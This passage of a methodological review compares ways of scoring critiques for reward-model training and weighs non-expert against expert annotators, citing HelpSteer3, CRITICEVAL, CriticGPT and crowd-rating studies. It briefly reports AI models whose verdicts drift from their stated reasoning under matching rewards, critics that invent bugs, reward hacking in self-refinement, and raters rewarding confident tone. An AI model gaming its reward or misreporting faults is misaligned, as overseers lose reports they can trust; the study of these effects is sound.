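| GPT-5 mini | 49.0% | 77.6% / 81.6% / 73.5% | 85.7% / 85.7% / 81.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 26.5% | 75.5% / 75.5% / 77.6% | 73.5% / 73.5% / 75.5% |

Every judge did better when it had a human critique to compare with, and the weaker two improved most. GPT-5 mini went from 24 correct answers to 42 when it compared core reasons, a difference too large to attribute to chance. The team chose GPT-5 mini with this method for its later work because the model cost $2 per million tokens, against $15 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

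The evidence for comparing core reasons rather than all reasons is much weaker. With F1, switching to core reasons gave Gemini 2.5 Pro three more correct items and GPT-5 mini four more, but GPT-4o mini one fewer. The best result in the table, 46 of 49, came from recall over all reasons. Even a score of 45 out of 49 has a wide 95% confidence interval, about 81% to 97%. So the experiment supports comparing with a human critique, but does not settle which reasons to compare.

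GPT-4o mini's 26.5% is odd, since random guessing would score about 50%. It would make sense if most of the 49 critiques were faulty and the model approved nearly all of them. In that case, rejecting every critique would score about 73%, roughly what GPT-4o mini achieved when it had a human critique for comparison. The description of the test omits the number of faulty critiques, so readers can't tell how much of that improvement was real. It also omits whether the researchers could see the human critiques while labelling. If they could, their labels probably lean towards agreement with those critiques.

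*CRITICEVAL* is larger and has similar results. Its 3,608 test items cover nine kinds of task, from translation to coding. GPT-4-turbo drafted the reference critiques, and human experts reviewed and revised them. A judge model scores other critiques from 1 to 10, with the reference fixed at 8. On the benchmark's smaller development set, GPT-4-turbo's scores had a rank correlation with human scores of 0.66 when it could see the reference and 0.47 when it couldn't, compared with a human average of 0.79. For two weaker judges, the correlation also fell by about 0.17 without the reference. GPT-3.5-turbo's correlation barely fell, but it was only 0.17 with the reference.

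All of these judges are old, and a 2026 model asked directly may do much better. Anyone who wants to work without human references can repeat the 49-item test with their own items and a current judge, preferably with a few hundred labels.

### Does it matter which model does the matching?

Wang, Liu and colleagues checked whether rationale consistency depends on the model that compares the lists. They computed the scores with Qwen-Plus, a fairly weak model that doesn't reason at length, and again with DeepSeek-R1. The two sets of scores agreed almost perfectly (R² = 0.983, where 1 means one set predicts the other exactly), with a typical difference of 0.6 percentage points. A cheap model is good enough for this step because comparing two short lists is easy.

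The researchers also scored models on a second set of human reasons. A different group of annotators had judged 350 pairs of creative writing, and the researchers kept the 207 on which the annotators agreed. The models ranked in much the same order on this set as on HelpSteer3, with a rank correlation of 0.85, but Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose to first place on creative writing.

These checks are reassuring about the matching and the ranking of models, but they don't test the lists of human reasons. Qwen-Plus and DeepSeek-R1 used the same lists, so a mistake in a list would affect both sets of scores equally. The two groups of annotators never judged the same pair, so the 0.85 doesn't measure how much they would agree on reasons. R² is computed on scores averaged over many pairs, so it hides errors on single critiques, which matter to a manager who uses the score to accept or reject an annotator's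 work.

Scores can also reflect familiarity with one group of annotators. When the team trained a reward model to match HelpSteer3's human reasons, its score rose by 12 percentage points on held-out HelpSteer3 pairs but by only 1.4 on the creative-writing set. The change of subject may explain some of the gap, but a project that trains and tests on the same annotators' critiques should still expect inflated scores.

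### Revising the response

The revision test measures whether a critique helps someone fix the response. A person or model rewrites the response using the critique, and the project grades the new version. The project doesn't need to know the correct criticisms in advance, but it must be able to grade the revision. Automatic tests can do that for code and mathematics, while open-ended writing needs another judge with its own biases.

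Editors also improve responses without critiques, so the test needs a control in which the same kind of editor works without one. In the HelpSteer3 editing experiment, answers edited with critiques scored 64.4 on AlpacaEval, 6.8 points above the unedited answers, but answers edited without critiques scored 67.4. On Arena Hard, answers edited with critiques scored 1.9 points higher than those edited without them. On MT Bench, a benchmark of medium difficulty, the scores were almost the same (9.12 out of 10 with critiques and 9.14 without).

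Wang, Zeng and colleagues attribute the reversal to the difficulty of the requests, but the margins of error are wide. If the two scores in each comparison are treated as independent, the gap is about 1.6 times its standard error on AlpacaEval and about 1.8 times on Arena Hard, both below the usual threshold of two. The experiment also measures the critic model's critiques directly and the annotators' only indirectly.

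*CRITICEVAL* gives a clearer result on mathematics and code, where tests decide whether a revision is right. Two open models revised the same responses with critiques from three sources:

| Source of the critique | Correct after revision by InternLM2-20B | Correct after revision by Llama 2 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 7.2% | 5.3% |
| InternLM2-20B | 10.3% | 12.5% |
| Reference, revised by human experts | 50.5% | 42.3% |

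Across the models tested, the editing model did worse on these tasks with its own critiques (13.0% correct) than with no critique (14.4%), and much better with the references (43.7%). On translation, chat and other open-ended tasks, a model's own critiques helped slightly.

Part of the reference critiques' advantage may come from giving away the answer. Lan and colleagues gave GPT-4-turbo the correct answers when it drafted critiques for mathematics and code. If a critique says that the total should be 42, the editor only has to copy that number. This is not a problem for a project that only wants better responses, but if the project wants to know whether the critic understood the fault, an adjudicator should check whether the critique simply states the solution.

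### Inferring the verdict from the critique

The last procedure needs no outside knowledge. A reader sees the critique without the responses and guesses which response the annotator preferred. Random guesses would be right half the time, so if readers are right 55% of the time, the critiques hardly support their verdicts. Before the test, someone has to delete any sentence that states the verdict, including the opening statement about helpfulness that HelpSteer3 requires.

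This test can find critiques that list faults in both answers without saying which ones matter. For example, an annotator might write that the Spain answer gets the date and city wrong and that the England answer gets the winner wrong. A reader who merely counted faults would choose the England answer, unless the critique added that the user had asked only for the winner. The test can also find critiques whose reasons contradict the verdict, which matching misses if the reasons themselves are good. Models can produce such critiques too. When Wang, Liu and colleagues rewarded a model only for matching human reasons, it began to give verdicts inconsistent with its own reasoning.

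A critique can pass the test of whether a reader can infer its verdict even if every claim in it is false. All of o3-mini's comments on the advertisements favour B, so any reader would infer its verdict correctly, and one-sided praise passes for the same reason. A high score should therefore never count as evidence that a critique is true. The test works best as a quick first check, since a critique that fails it probably needs rewriting whether or not its claims are true.

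### When the answer key is wrong

Matching depends on the assumption that the human list is right and complete. If it isn't, a better critique can get a worse score. Suppose that a pair of responses has five true reasons. The annotators found three of them, missed two, and added one that is false, so their list has four. A perfect critic states all five true reasons and matches three:

| Critique | Reasons stated | Matched | Recall | Precision | F1 |
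|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All five true reasons | 5 | 3 | 75% | 60% | 67% |
| The annotators' four, including the false one | 4 | 4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The missing reasons lower the perfect critic's precision, and the false one lowers its recall. Gaps in the list don't affect a recall-only score, like rationale consistency, as long as the critic has enough room to state everything, but false entries still lower the score.

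The advertising example also has a doubtful entry, since the user's limit of 100 may have meant words. The annotators counted characters, and Wang, Liu and colleagues do the same in the table that presents the example, but their main text describes the limit as a word count. If the limit was in words, a model that correctly said A met it would get no credit for that point and could score at most 75%, while o3's score of 75% would include credit for a mistake.

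Their Thatcher example shows how an omission from the list can lower a score under F1 but not under recall. GPT-5, which had left the remark about Hurd's first name off the list, was also one of the models tested. It criticised response A for turning to Geoffrey Howe and not mentioning Douglas Hurd. This was arguably its most useful point, but it matched nothing on the list. GPT-5 still scored 100% on recall because its other points covered all three listed reasons. Its F1 score would have been 86%, because one of its four printed reasons was unmatched.

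The example also shows how much of the answer key comes from GPT-5. It decided which remarks counted, merged three people's comments, dropped points on which they conflicted, and could add detail from the responses to make a vague remark specific. Models that share GPT-5's idea of a good reason, and especially GPT-5 itself, may have an advantage on such a list. The researchers checked 93 lists only against the annotators' critiques, and didn't test whether the annotators were right.

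The same assumption underlies Wang, Wang and colleagues' finding that 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct verdicts came with flawed critiques, as did 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's and 44% of those from RM-R1, a 7-billion-parameter reward model. "Flawed" means that Gemini 2.5 Pro found too little similarity to the human critique. Some of these critiques may have been sound but made different points. In the 49-item test, Gemini 2.5 Pro's F1 scores were wrong for four critiques with core reasons and seven with all reasons, so matching alone probably has an error rate of 8% to 14%. The ranking of the three models is probably more reliable than the percentages.

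Still, the 49-item test is the best evidence for using human critiques as an answer key. The researchers judged for themselves whether each critique was correct, and their judgments usually agreed with those based on similarity to the human critique. The test can't support using human critiques this way for medical or legal advice, which HelpSteer3 excludes and where a non-expert's critique is more likely to be wrong.

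A project can measure this problem on its own data by sampling the model reasons that matched nothing on the reference list and having an expert mark each as true or false. If most are true, the list is incomplete, and the true ones can be added to it. *CRITICEVAL* allows for incomplete references by fixing the reference's score at 8 out of 10, so a critique can score higher than the reference. That isn't possible when the score is the percentage of a list that a critique matches. Lan and colleagues also plan to add critiques from newer models to the references if they are better than the existing ones.

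### What a score of 0.4 means

Wang, Liu and colleagues tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the strongest reached a rationale consistency of only about 0.4. They take this as a sign that language models can't yet replace human annotators as a source of reasons.

The score of 0.4 measures recall, so it doesn't mean that 60% of the models' reasons were wrong. A critique can consist entirely of true reasons and recover only 40% of someone else's list. The models could get this score by fully matching two reasons in five or by half-matching four. The limit on the number of reasons and the strict marking also lower the score.

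Most of all, the comparison that would give the number a meaning is missing: how much of the list would one human annotator recover? Each list combines the reasons of three people, and one person seldom notices everything that three do. The paper prints two HelpSteer3 cases with the comments of each annotator, so a rough count is possible:

| Case | Reasons on the combined list | Annotator 1 | Annotator 2 | Annotator 3 |
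|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thatcher and hypnosis | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Plot of the series *Continuum* | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

On average, an annotator supplied 39% of the list, almost exactly the score of the best models. Two cases are weak evidence. The printed comments are abridged, which lowers the annotators' scores, but the lists include the annotators' own reasons, an advantage no model had. Still, 0.4 could be close to what one careful person would achieve. HelpSteer3 has three annotators' critiques for each response, so one could test this by building the lists from two annotators and scoring the third.

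Differences in rationale consistency between models are easier to interpret than its absolute level, because the lists were the same for every model. o3-mini was about as accurate as o3, but its rationale consistency was almost 50% lower. This is good evidence that o3-mini reached its verdicts for different reasons than the annotators did. We would need adjudication to know whether its reasons were false. For example, o3-mini was right that B's advertisements contained emoji, but the annotators didn't think it mattered.

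## How non-experts' critiques compare with experts'

Rationale consistency rewards a model for agreeing with annotators, so a high score means little if the annotators' reasons are poor. Most projects use contractors or crowd workers as annotators, and an expert might have noticed other things or explained them better.

Several teams have compared people with different levels of expertise, but only some asked non-experts for written critiques. Others asked only for ratings, or for a yes or no on whether a response contained a certain kind of error. Ratings and error marks can show that a non-expert overlooked a mistake, but not how well they would have explained one they noticed.

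### Contractors who review code

*LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny et al., 2024) compares contractors' and language models' critiques of short Python programs. The contractors came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. They could run the code, consult manuals and decline tasks, although they declined only 4%.

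The team needed programs whose bugs it already knew. For one set, contractors inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. They described each bug as if they had found it in a code review, and checked that a language model asked to criticise the code missed it in at least one of three attempts. The other set consisted of programs from ChatGPT's ordinary training data that an earlier reviewer had marked down for a clear fault. These natural bugs were less severe and easier to find, which makes sense because a person had already found each one.

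Contractors then rated critiques of these programs, four at a time, without knowing who or what had written them. They had a description of the known bug and judged whether each critique mentioned that bug, whether it missed any other severe problem, and whether it contained a nitpick or an invented problem. They also gave each critique an overall rating.

Both ChatGPT and CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to write critiques, caught many more of the inserted bugs than the contractors did, and raters preferred the models' critiques more than 80% of the time. On the natural bugs, raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to those of the contractors 63% of the time. But the contractors' critiques contained far fewer nitpicks and invented bugs than either model's.

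An example from the paper shows both of the model's tendencies. A user wanted a function that would open files only from a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked only that the file's path began with "/safedir", so it would also accept files in a folder called "/safedir2". CriticGPT pointed out this flaw. It also criticized the code for opening files only for reading, although the user hadn't asked to write to them.

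McAleese and colleagues read the contractors' critiques to find out why they caught fewer bugs. They attributed most of the gap to length, since the contractors made fewer comments. Missing knowledge, for instance of a particular Python library, was the second cause, and the difficulty of the bugs was the third. So even among people with years of experience, effort seems to have mattered more than knowledge.

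The study compared written critiques by contractors and models. No expert reviewer took part, and the researchers expected that some people could beat the models. The rates of invented bugs are for models from 2024, so they are probably a poor guide to current ones. The finding that an experienced contractor with 50 minutes and a working copy of the code often misses a serious bug should still hold. A contractor's critique that reports no fault is therefore weak evidence that the code has none.

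Contractors also had trouble judging critiques. When two of them compared the same pair of critiques of poorly rated code from real use, they often disagreed about which was better. They agreed much more often when the code had an inserted bug and they had a description of it. They also tended to rate their own bug descriptions higher than independent raters did. A project that asks contractors to check one another's critiques will likely have the same problems unless it gives them a reference to check against.

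### Contractors with a model's help

The team also paired contractors with CriticGPT by filling in the review form with its comments before they started work. Contractors often kept a comment unchanged or deleted it, and less often reworded one or added their own.

These joint critiques covered the serious problems much better than the critiques contractors wrote alone, and raters preferred them 60% of the time. They covered no more of these problems than CriticGPT alone, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs. The contractors therefore helped mainly by removing false or trivial comments. This suggests that many contractors can recognise a false claim about code even when they wouldn't have found the real bug.

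McAleese and colleagues could adjust how many problems the critic reported. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and kept the one with the highest total of a reward model's score and a bonus for each comment. A larger bonus produced critiques that found more real bugs but also reported more that didn't exist. The researchers didn't know which balance would produce the best training data, because testing this would have required a separate round of data collection for each setting.

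CriticGPT also reviewed ChatGPT's answers to general requests, most of which had nothing to do with code. It criticised a large number of answers that a first annotator had rated "flawless". Where it reported a problem, a contractor reviewed the answer with the critique at hand, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem lowered the rating substantially. When a second contractor rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the first group included only answers in which CriticGPT had reported a problem, and a confident critique may have persuaded some contractors to see a fault. Still, the fourfold difference suggests that the first annotator missed many serious problems.

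Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions to a hard competition programming problem was correct, without running the code. Comments from an early critic model made no significant difference to their accuracy, and McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic couldn't find the bugs either.

Pre-filled comments carry a further risk for a project that collects critiques to train a reward model. Contractors seldom added comments, so any fault the critic model missed probably went unmentioned. The project would then pay for human critiques but train partly on another model's reasons and omissions. This remains a concern with newer models, whose reasons still often differ from annotators'. A project can limit the damage by recording which comments came from the model, or by having annotators write their own reasons before they see the model's.

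### Crowd workers and professional translators

Translation allows a direct comparison between non-experts and professionals, because both can judge the same sentences. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (Freitag, Foster and colleagues, 2021) used news articles from the 2020 edition of WMT, a yearly contest between translation systems. It covered 1,418 passages, mostly single sentences, translated from English into German and 2,000 from Chinese into English. Each passage had ten translations, two or three by humans and the rest by machines.

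Each version received one rating from a crowd worker and three from professional translators, on a scale from 0 (no meaning preserved) to 6 (perfect). All the raters were native speakers of the target language. The table averages the published scores, leaving out one human translation into German that was a deliberate paraphrase.

| Translations | Crowd workers | Professional translators |
|---|---|---|
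| English–German, human | 5.3 | 5.0 |
| English–German, machine | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Chinese–English, human | 5.1 | 4.3 |
| Chinese–English, machine | 5.0 | 4.0 |

The crowd workers gave every translation a score of about 5. For English–German, they nearly agreed with the professionals about the human translations, but rated the machine translations 1.3 points higher than the professionals did. The two groups therefore disagreed most about the translations with the most to criticise. For Chinese–English, the professionals ranked both human translations above all the machine translations, while the crowd workers gave their highest score to a machine translation and ranked one of the two human translations seventh of ten.

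Linguists reworded an existing German translation as much as they could without changing its meaning. Crowd workers ranked this paraphrase fifth, while professionals ranked it third, ahead of every machine translation system. Freitag and colleagues take this as evidence that crowd workers prefer literal translations, which are easier to check. If so, non-experts sometimes mark down a correct response because it is unusual.

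A separate group of professionals marked individual errors in the translations and gave each a type and a severity. In English–German, they rated 24% of accuracy errors, such as mistranslations, as major, compared with 2% of fluency errors. In Chinese–English, the figures were 69% and 11%. A mistranslated sentence can be perfectly fluent, so a reader can't spot the error from the translation alone. Someone who judged mainly by how the text read would therefore miss most of the serious errors and give a score of around 5.

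This explanation fits the scores, but the crowd workers gave only ratings, and a 5 doesn't show whether the worker missed an error or saw it and thought it minor. The machines are long out of date, but the finding about raters probably matters more as models improve, because the remaining errors are harder to see.

### Confident mistakes

Crowd workers also miss mistakes that take no professional training to find. For *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) recruited workers through Prolific, an online marketplace for research participants. All were native English speakers whose earlier work had a 100% approval rate. They read news summaries, product descriptions and how-to answers by five language models, and marked whether each contained certain kinds of error. Their instructions were to check facts with Wikipedia or Google.

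The researchers had secretly varied the tone of the responses. They told the same five models to sound unsure and cautious in some responses and authoritative and persuasive in others, and gave no instruction about tone for the rest. They then carefully marked errors themselves in a sample of these responses.

| Tone | Factual errors: crowd workers | Factual errors: researchers | Departures from the request: crowd workers | Departures from the request: researchers |
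|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 8.5% | 14.6% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% | 5.0% | 15.2% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 2.6% | 19.3% |

In the assertive responses, the crowd workers marked factual errors at less than a tenth of the researchers' rate. The workers reported fewer errors as the tone became more confident, but the researchers did not. The researchers' figures are rough, because they checked 300 responses for each type of error across five settings, or about 60 per setting. The rise in their rate from 20.3% to 24.6% could be due to chance, but the gap between the researchers and the workers is too large to explain that way.

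The crowd workers missed many departures from the request, which are statements that change information the user supplied, such as a summary that alters a fact in the article. A reader can find these by comparing the two texts, without outside knowledge. The crowd workers also missed repetition, marking 3.2% of responses written in complex language as repetitive, while the researchers marked 15.2%. The researchers were careful readers but not specialists in the subjects of the responses, so the gap in this study probably comes more from attention than from knowledge.

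Part of the difference may also come from how the researchers counted errors. They used the majority answer for each response, so an error that only one worker noticed was left out of the crowd's total. A written critique would have recorded that worker's reason.

The crowd workers also reported errors that probably weren't there. To check that workers were paying attention, Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them a response that a model had written for a different prompt. Workers correctly rated these off-topic responses lower than the alternative over 97% of the time. But they also marked them as having more factual errors and self-contradictions, neither of which depends on the prompt. The researchers suspect that workers formed an overall opinion first and then found errors to match it. If annotators write critiques the same way, some of the reasons they give will be rationalisations.

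The study used models from 2023 and collected yes-or-no marks instead of critiques, but its finding about tone is still a concern for reward models. Workers' overall quality ratings rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), so a reward model trained on such ratings may learn to reward a confident tone. Critiques that point out false sentences could counteract this, but only if annotators notice those sentences.

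### The reasons that experts write

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, directly compared the written reasons of experts and non-experts. They hired 13 freelancers, each with at least a bachelor's degree in one of seven fields, such as biology, law or history, and work experience in it. The freelancers were closer to specialist annotators than to expert reviewers. Each read a question from Reddit and two answers, chose the better answer and wrote a paragraph explaining the choice, which took 15 to 30 minutes.

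The non-expert comments came from crowd workers who had compared answers by WebGPT, a 2021 OpenAI system that answered questions using web pages. The researchers drew 50 comments from each group and noted which qualities each comment mentioned and which of these had decided the verdict.

| | Experts | Crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a comment | 174 words | 46 words |
| Comments that mention factual accuracy | 36 of 50 | 20 of 50 |
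| Comments in which completeness was decisive | 12 of 50 | 6 of 50 |

Crowd workers and experts both most often judged answers by how easy they were to understand. Crowd workers were much more likely than experts to judge by conciseness or specific detail, which they could assess without knowing the subject.

Asked whether the body absorbs all blood clots, one person with a clotting disorder answered that they took blood thinners "to make that happen faster". An expert objected that thinners can't break down a clot, but a reader without medical knowledge would have little reason to doubt a patient's account of their own medicine. Crowd workers could still write good reasons when they could see the evidence. One noticed that an answer called pi bonds the weakest kind of chemical bond, while its sources said only that pi bonds were weaker than sigma bonds.

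The comparison has a serious weakness, because the two groups judged different questions and filled in different forms. Experts were asked specifically about factual errors, and to give a quotation, an explanation and, if possible, a reference. They were also asked whether each answer covered every part of the question. Crowd workers could skip the comment. Any annotator would probably write more about facts on the experts' form. The difference in completeness, 12 against 6, is also small enough to be due to chance.

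The experts also made doubtful judgments. One expert, judging answers to the question of why people go bald on top of the head and not at the sides, preferred an answer because it covered both hormonal and environmental causes. The environmental cause was that the top of the head gets more sun, which isn't an established explanation for this pattern of baldness. The same expert rightly objected that baldness is mostly genetic.

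Experts sometimes disagreed even when each had a good reason. For a question about how a loudspeaker produces several frequencies at once, one answer compared sound to ocean waves. One physicist rejected it because ocean waves and sound waves move differently, and another preferred it because the comparison made the idea easy to grasp. Both reasons are true, and the experts disagreed only about which mattered more to the person asking. Expertise gives an annotator more true reasons to choose from, but it doesn't determine which one is the core reason.

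### Critiques of visual design

Design depends more on judgement, and two design studies collected critiques from experts and non-experts on the same items. In *Structuring, Aggregating, and Evaluating Crowdsourced Design Critique*, Luther, Tolentino and colleagues (2015) first had three crowd workers write free comments on eight designs. They wanted each comment to refer to a design principle, name a specific problem and suggest a fix, but only 5 of 65 comments did all three. Giving workers separate boxes for the problem and the reason didn't help much.

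The team then wrote a list of 70 ready-made statements, such as "Too much text", that workers could choose from before adding a comment. For each of three event posters, 14 crowd workers and three professional designers picked the statements that applied. The professionals together chose 18 to 20 statements per poster, which the researchers treated as the correct ones. Groups of 10 to 14 crowd workers found 40% to 60% of these statements.

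The crowd matched the professionals' list only somewhat better than chance. If 14 people each picked four of the 70 statements at random, they would on average cover about 56% of any list. But the real crowd agreed with one another more than random critics would and used only 25 to 33 different statements per poster. A random choice of that many would match 36% to 47% of the professionals' list. On the same figures, more than half of the statements the crowd chose weren't on the professionals' list, though some of these may have been sound, since the professionals often disagreed with one another too.

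Yuan, Luther and colleagues (2016), in *Almost an Expert*, tested whether a rubric, a list of design principles from the course's teachers, would make novices' critiques as helpful as experts'. Fifteen students each submitted a design for a weather dashboard. Twelve experts, who had both a degree and work experience in design, and 24 novices then critiqued the designs, some with the rubric and some without. The students rated how helpful each critique was, without knowing who had written it.

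Without the rubric, the students found the experts' critiques more helpful than the novices', but with it the difference was not statistically significant. With only 36 critics divided among four conditions, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Yuan and colleagues also recruited almost all the experts from one online marketplace and almost all the novices from another, so the comparison partly reflects differences between the marketplaces.

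The students gave higher ratings to critiques that were longer, more specific and more positive in tone. The rubric increased all three qualities in novices' critiques, whereas expertise was associated only with greater length. In what they call an informal evaluation, the researchers compared critiques by experts without the rubric and novices with it. The highly rated expert critiques more often explained clearly why something was a problem, while the novices' explanations tended to be shallow and only loosely connected to the problem.

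Students' ratings of how helpful a critique is are a poor measure of its accuracy, particularly because the students preferred encouragement. A reward model trained on such ratings might learn to favour praise. Luther and colleagues had earlier found that designers overrated the effect of crowd critiques. In a contest with 18 designers, half received crowd critiques and half generic feedback. Those who received crowd critiques reported noticing more problems and producing a better design, but outside judges saw few differences between the two groups' designs.

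### Qualities a reader can see

A more recent study suggests that crowd workers judge well when the text contains what they need to judge it. In *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025) tested crowd workers on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model looks up documents before it answers. They had 420 workers compare pairs of responses that people and language models had written from retrieved documents. The workers answered questions such as which response was easier to follow, covered more aspects of the topic or gave more detail. Five workers judged each pair, and the researchers gave more weight to workers whose judgments seemed more reliable. When they compared a sample with experts' judgments, they found no sign that the workers had systematically failed at the task.

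The researchers left out factual correctness because judging it would have required comparing the response with its sources in detail. Factual errors are roughly the kind that the workers in Hosking and colleagues' study missed. The researchers also collected only verdicts, so their result supports using crowd workers to label the qualities they did test, but doesn't show whether the workers could justify those labels.

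Experts' agreement with one another is also a sensible yardstick for non-experts, and *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) uses it. Three of its researchers, two senior professors of communication and a junior scholar trained by one of them, each made 1,050 judgments of conversations, using the same questions and scales as crowd workers. The paper takes the median of the three expert ratings as the reference, then compares how well crowd workers and language models agree with it to how well the experts agree with one another.

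The same check would make sense in other fields. In Freitag and colleagues' Chinese–English data, the strictest professional translator gave error scores 26% above average and the most lenient 29% below. If a project compares a contractor with only one expert, the difference may reflect that expert's strictness.

### Which faults non-experts notice, miss and invent

The studies differ in their tasks, but they point the same way.

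| Fault | What non-experts did | What it takes to find it |
|---|---|---|
| Off-topic answers, or text that is hard to follow | Usually noticed, and often made decisive | Reading the response |
| Repetition, or a summary that alters the source | Often missed, especially in confident prose | Careful reading |
| Factual errors | Mostly missed when the text sounded sure of itself | Looking things up, or knowing the subject |
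| Mistranslations | Gave high ratings anyway | Knowing both languages |
| Missing content | Seldom treated as decisive | Knowing what a full answer contains |
| Subtle bugs in code | Missed more often than a 2024 model did | Time, testing and knowledge of the libraries |

Non-experts miss more faults than they invent, at least in code, where OpenAI's contractors reported few bugs that didn't exist. The evidence on invented faults is thinner outside code. Workers who disliked an off-topic response reported factual errors in it, and others seem to have marked down unusual but correct translations. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowd workers also marked formatting errors in 3.2% of the responses with no instruction about tone, while the researchers marked none. That difference may be chance, because the researchers' sample had only about 60 responses.

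Lists of reasons drawn from non-experts' critiques are therefore likely to have gaps, especially on difficult material. Expert checks of the unmatched reasons matter most when a project scores a reward model by F1 against such lists.

### Noticing or explaining

In tasks where errors can be checked, non-experts lag behind experts mostly in noticing the errors. OpenAI's contractors failed to mention the inserted bugs, and Prolific workers failed to mark false statements. Explaining an error is often easy once someone has found it. For example, a critic who sees that "/safedir2" passes the check can explain the problem in one sentence. Contractors could also recognise many of CriticGPT's false claims, which suggests that they knew enough to judge an error once someone had pointed it out.

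In design, explaining a problem seems harder than finding it. The novices in Yuan and colleagues' study found problems but gave shallow reasons for them. Most people can see that a poster is cluttered, but it takes some training to explain that viewers have no clear place to look first. A novice may judge a design correctly, and even locate the problem, but give a reason that a reward model can't learn much from.

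These studies can't fully separate the skill of spotting a flaw from the skill of explaining it, because a rubric helps with both. A worker who reads "Too much text" in a rubric learns what to look for and is also given the explanation. Xu and colleagues' form helped experts in the same two ways.

A project can run a small experiment on its own material to find out whether its non-experts have trouble noticing faults or explaining them. It needs perhaps 50 responses in which an expert has found and explained the main fault. One group of non-experts critiques the responses without help. Another group gets the same responses with the faulty passage highlighted and explains what is wrong. The expert then marks both sets of critiques without knowing which group wrote them. If the second group explains the faults well, the problem is noticing them, and the project should give annotators more time,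 tools or a model that suggests where to look. If the second group's explanations are still poor, the project needs a better form or different people.

### Training a reward model on both

None of these studies trained the same reward model on non-experts' and experts' critiques of the same items, the comparison that would matter most to a project deciding whom to hire. Experts' critiques may be better and still make little difference to the reward model, for example if most of its errors concern qualities that any reader can judge.

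HelpSteer3 used different rules to admit annotators to its General, STEM and Code parts, but the parts also have different prompts, so comparing them doesn't cleanly test the effect of expertise. If a reward model trained on the Code critiques did better than one trained on the General critiques, the reason could be that faults are easier to point out in code.

A fair test would use one set of response pairs and one set of preference labels, preferably from experts. Non-experts and experts would each write critiques of every pair. Researchers would then train the same starting model three times, once with labels alone, once with labels and non-experts' critiques, and once with labels and experts' critiques. The labels-only run would show whether either kind of critique helped. All three runs need the same labels, because otherwise an advantage for the experts might come from better labels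 rather than better critiques.

The project should also account for critique length, because the experts in Xu and colleagues' study wrote nearly four times as much as the crowd workers, and a longer critique gives a model more reasons to match. It could ask both groups for the same number of reasons, or repeat the expert condition with only the first few reasons from each critique. A new group of experts should label the test pairs and mark whether the reward model's reasons are true, since a model trained on one group's critiques will tend to score best when that group supplies the answers.

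## How to ask non-experts for critiques

In Yuan and colleagues' study of design feedback, novices wrote longer and more specific critiques when they had a rubric. The instructions a project gives its annotators can therefore matter as much as whom it hires. HelpSteer3 is a useful example because NVIDIA published its annotator guidelines, and some of its choices visibly affected the critiques.

### Admission and training

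The cheapest way to screen annotators is to use an online marketplace's filters. *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025) accepted only Prolific workers who lived in the United States, spoke English as their main language, had an undergraduate degree and had an approval rate of at least 99%. These filters remove some careless people but don't show whether the rest can write a critique. The workers in Hosking and colleagues' study had perfect approval rates and still missed most of the factual errors in confidently written text.

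It is better to see a sample of each person's work before the real work starts. For *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, Pan, He and colleagues (2024) hired 23 people through the freelancing marketplace Upwork to score college application essays. All were native English speakers who had a humanities degree or taught a humanities subject. They first scored trial essays of known quality, some by professional essayists and some by middle-school pupils. These annotators gave only scores, and someone can rank a professional above a schoolchild without being able to explain why. A trial for critique writers should therefore ask for critiques, ideally of responses with planted errors.

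A trial can also show which part of the instructions a person has misunderstood. *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?* (2023) used qualification tasks that each tested a particular part, such as whether a worker had read an explanation correctly. It also dropped workers who finished a task in under five seconds. For the first dataset in the HelpSteer series, NVIDIA gave annotators a training course and admitted only those who passed preliminary assignments.

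If many people make the same mistake, the instructions are probably at fault. When NVIDIA began collecting edited responses for HelpSteer3, editors often ignored the feedback and changed what they thought needed changing, so Wang and colleagues had some of the work redone. A pilot also shows how long the task takes. For *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark of texts with evidence marked, researchers paid crowd workers $1.50 per document, expecting a short task. It took 21 minutes on average, so workers earned about $4.30 an hour.

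Longer instructions don't always help. *Why Is That Relevant?* (McDonnell, Lease and colleagues, 2016) asked crowd workers to judge whether web pages were relevant to a search. The first instructions gave detailed definitions and examples, but workers disliked the reading and became less sure how to classify a page. Each clarification exposed new borderline cases, so the team switched to a few sentences and answer options that needed no explanation. NVIDIA's guidelines are several pages long, which probably suits contractors who do the same job for weeks better than workers who may do it once.

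The training a vendor gives its annotators can also affect the data. In HelpSteer3, Scale AI's annotators often called one response "better", while Translated's annotators, who judged the Multilingual part, chose "slightly better" more often. Wang and colleagues suspect that the vendors trained people differently, although the multilingual prompts may have been easier. A project manager should approve the guidelines and also ask to see the vendor's training material.

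### One response or two

HelpSteer3 annotators critiqued two responses separately and also compared them. They took each response in turn, rating it from 1 to 5 for correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, and writing 50 to 250 words about it alone. They could return to the first critique before submitting. Wang and colleagues allowed this because seeing both responses helps annotators calibrate their judgments and keeps them from being too harsh about minor faults. Annotators compared the two responses in a justification of 10 to 50 words.

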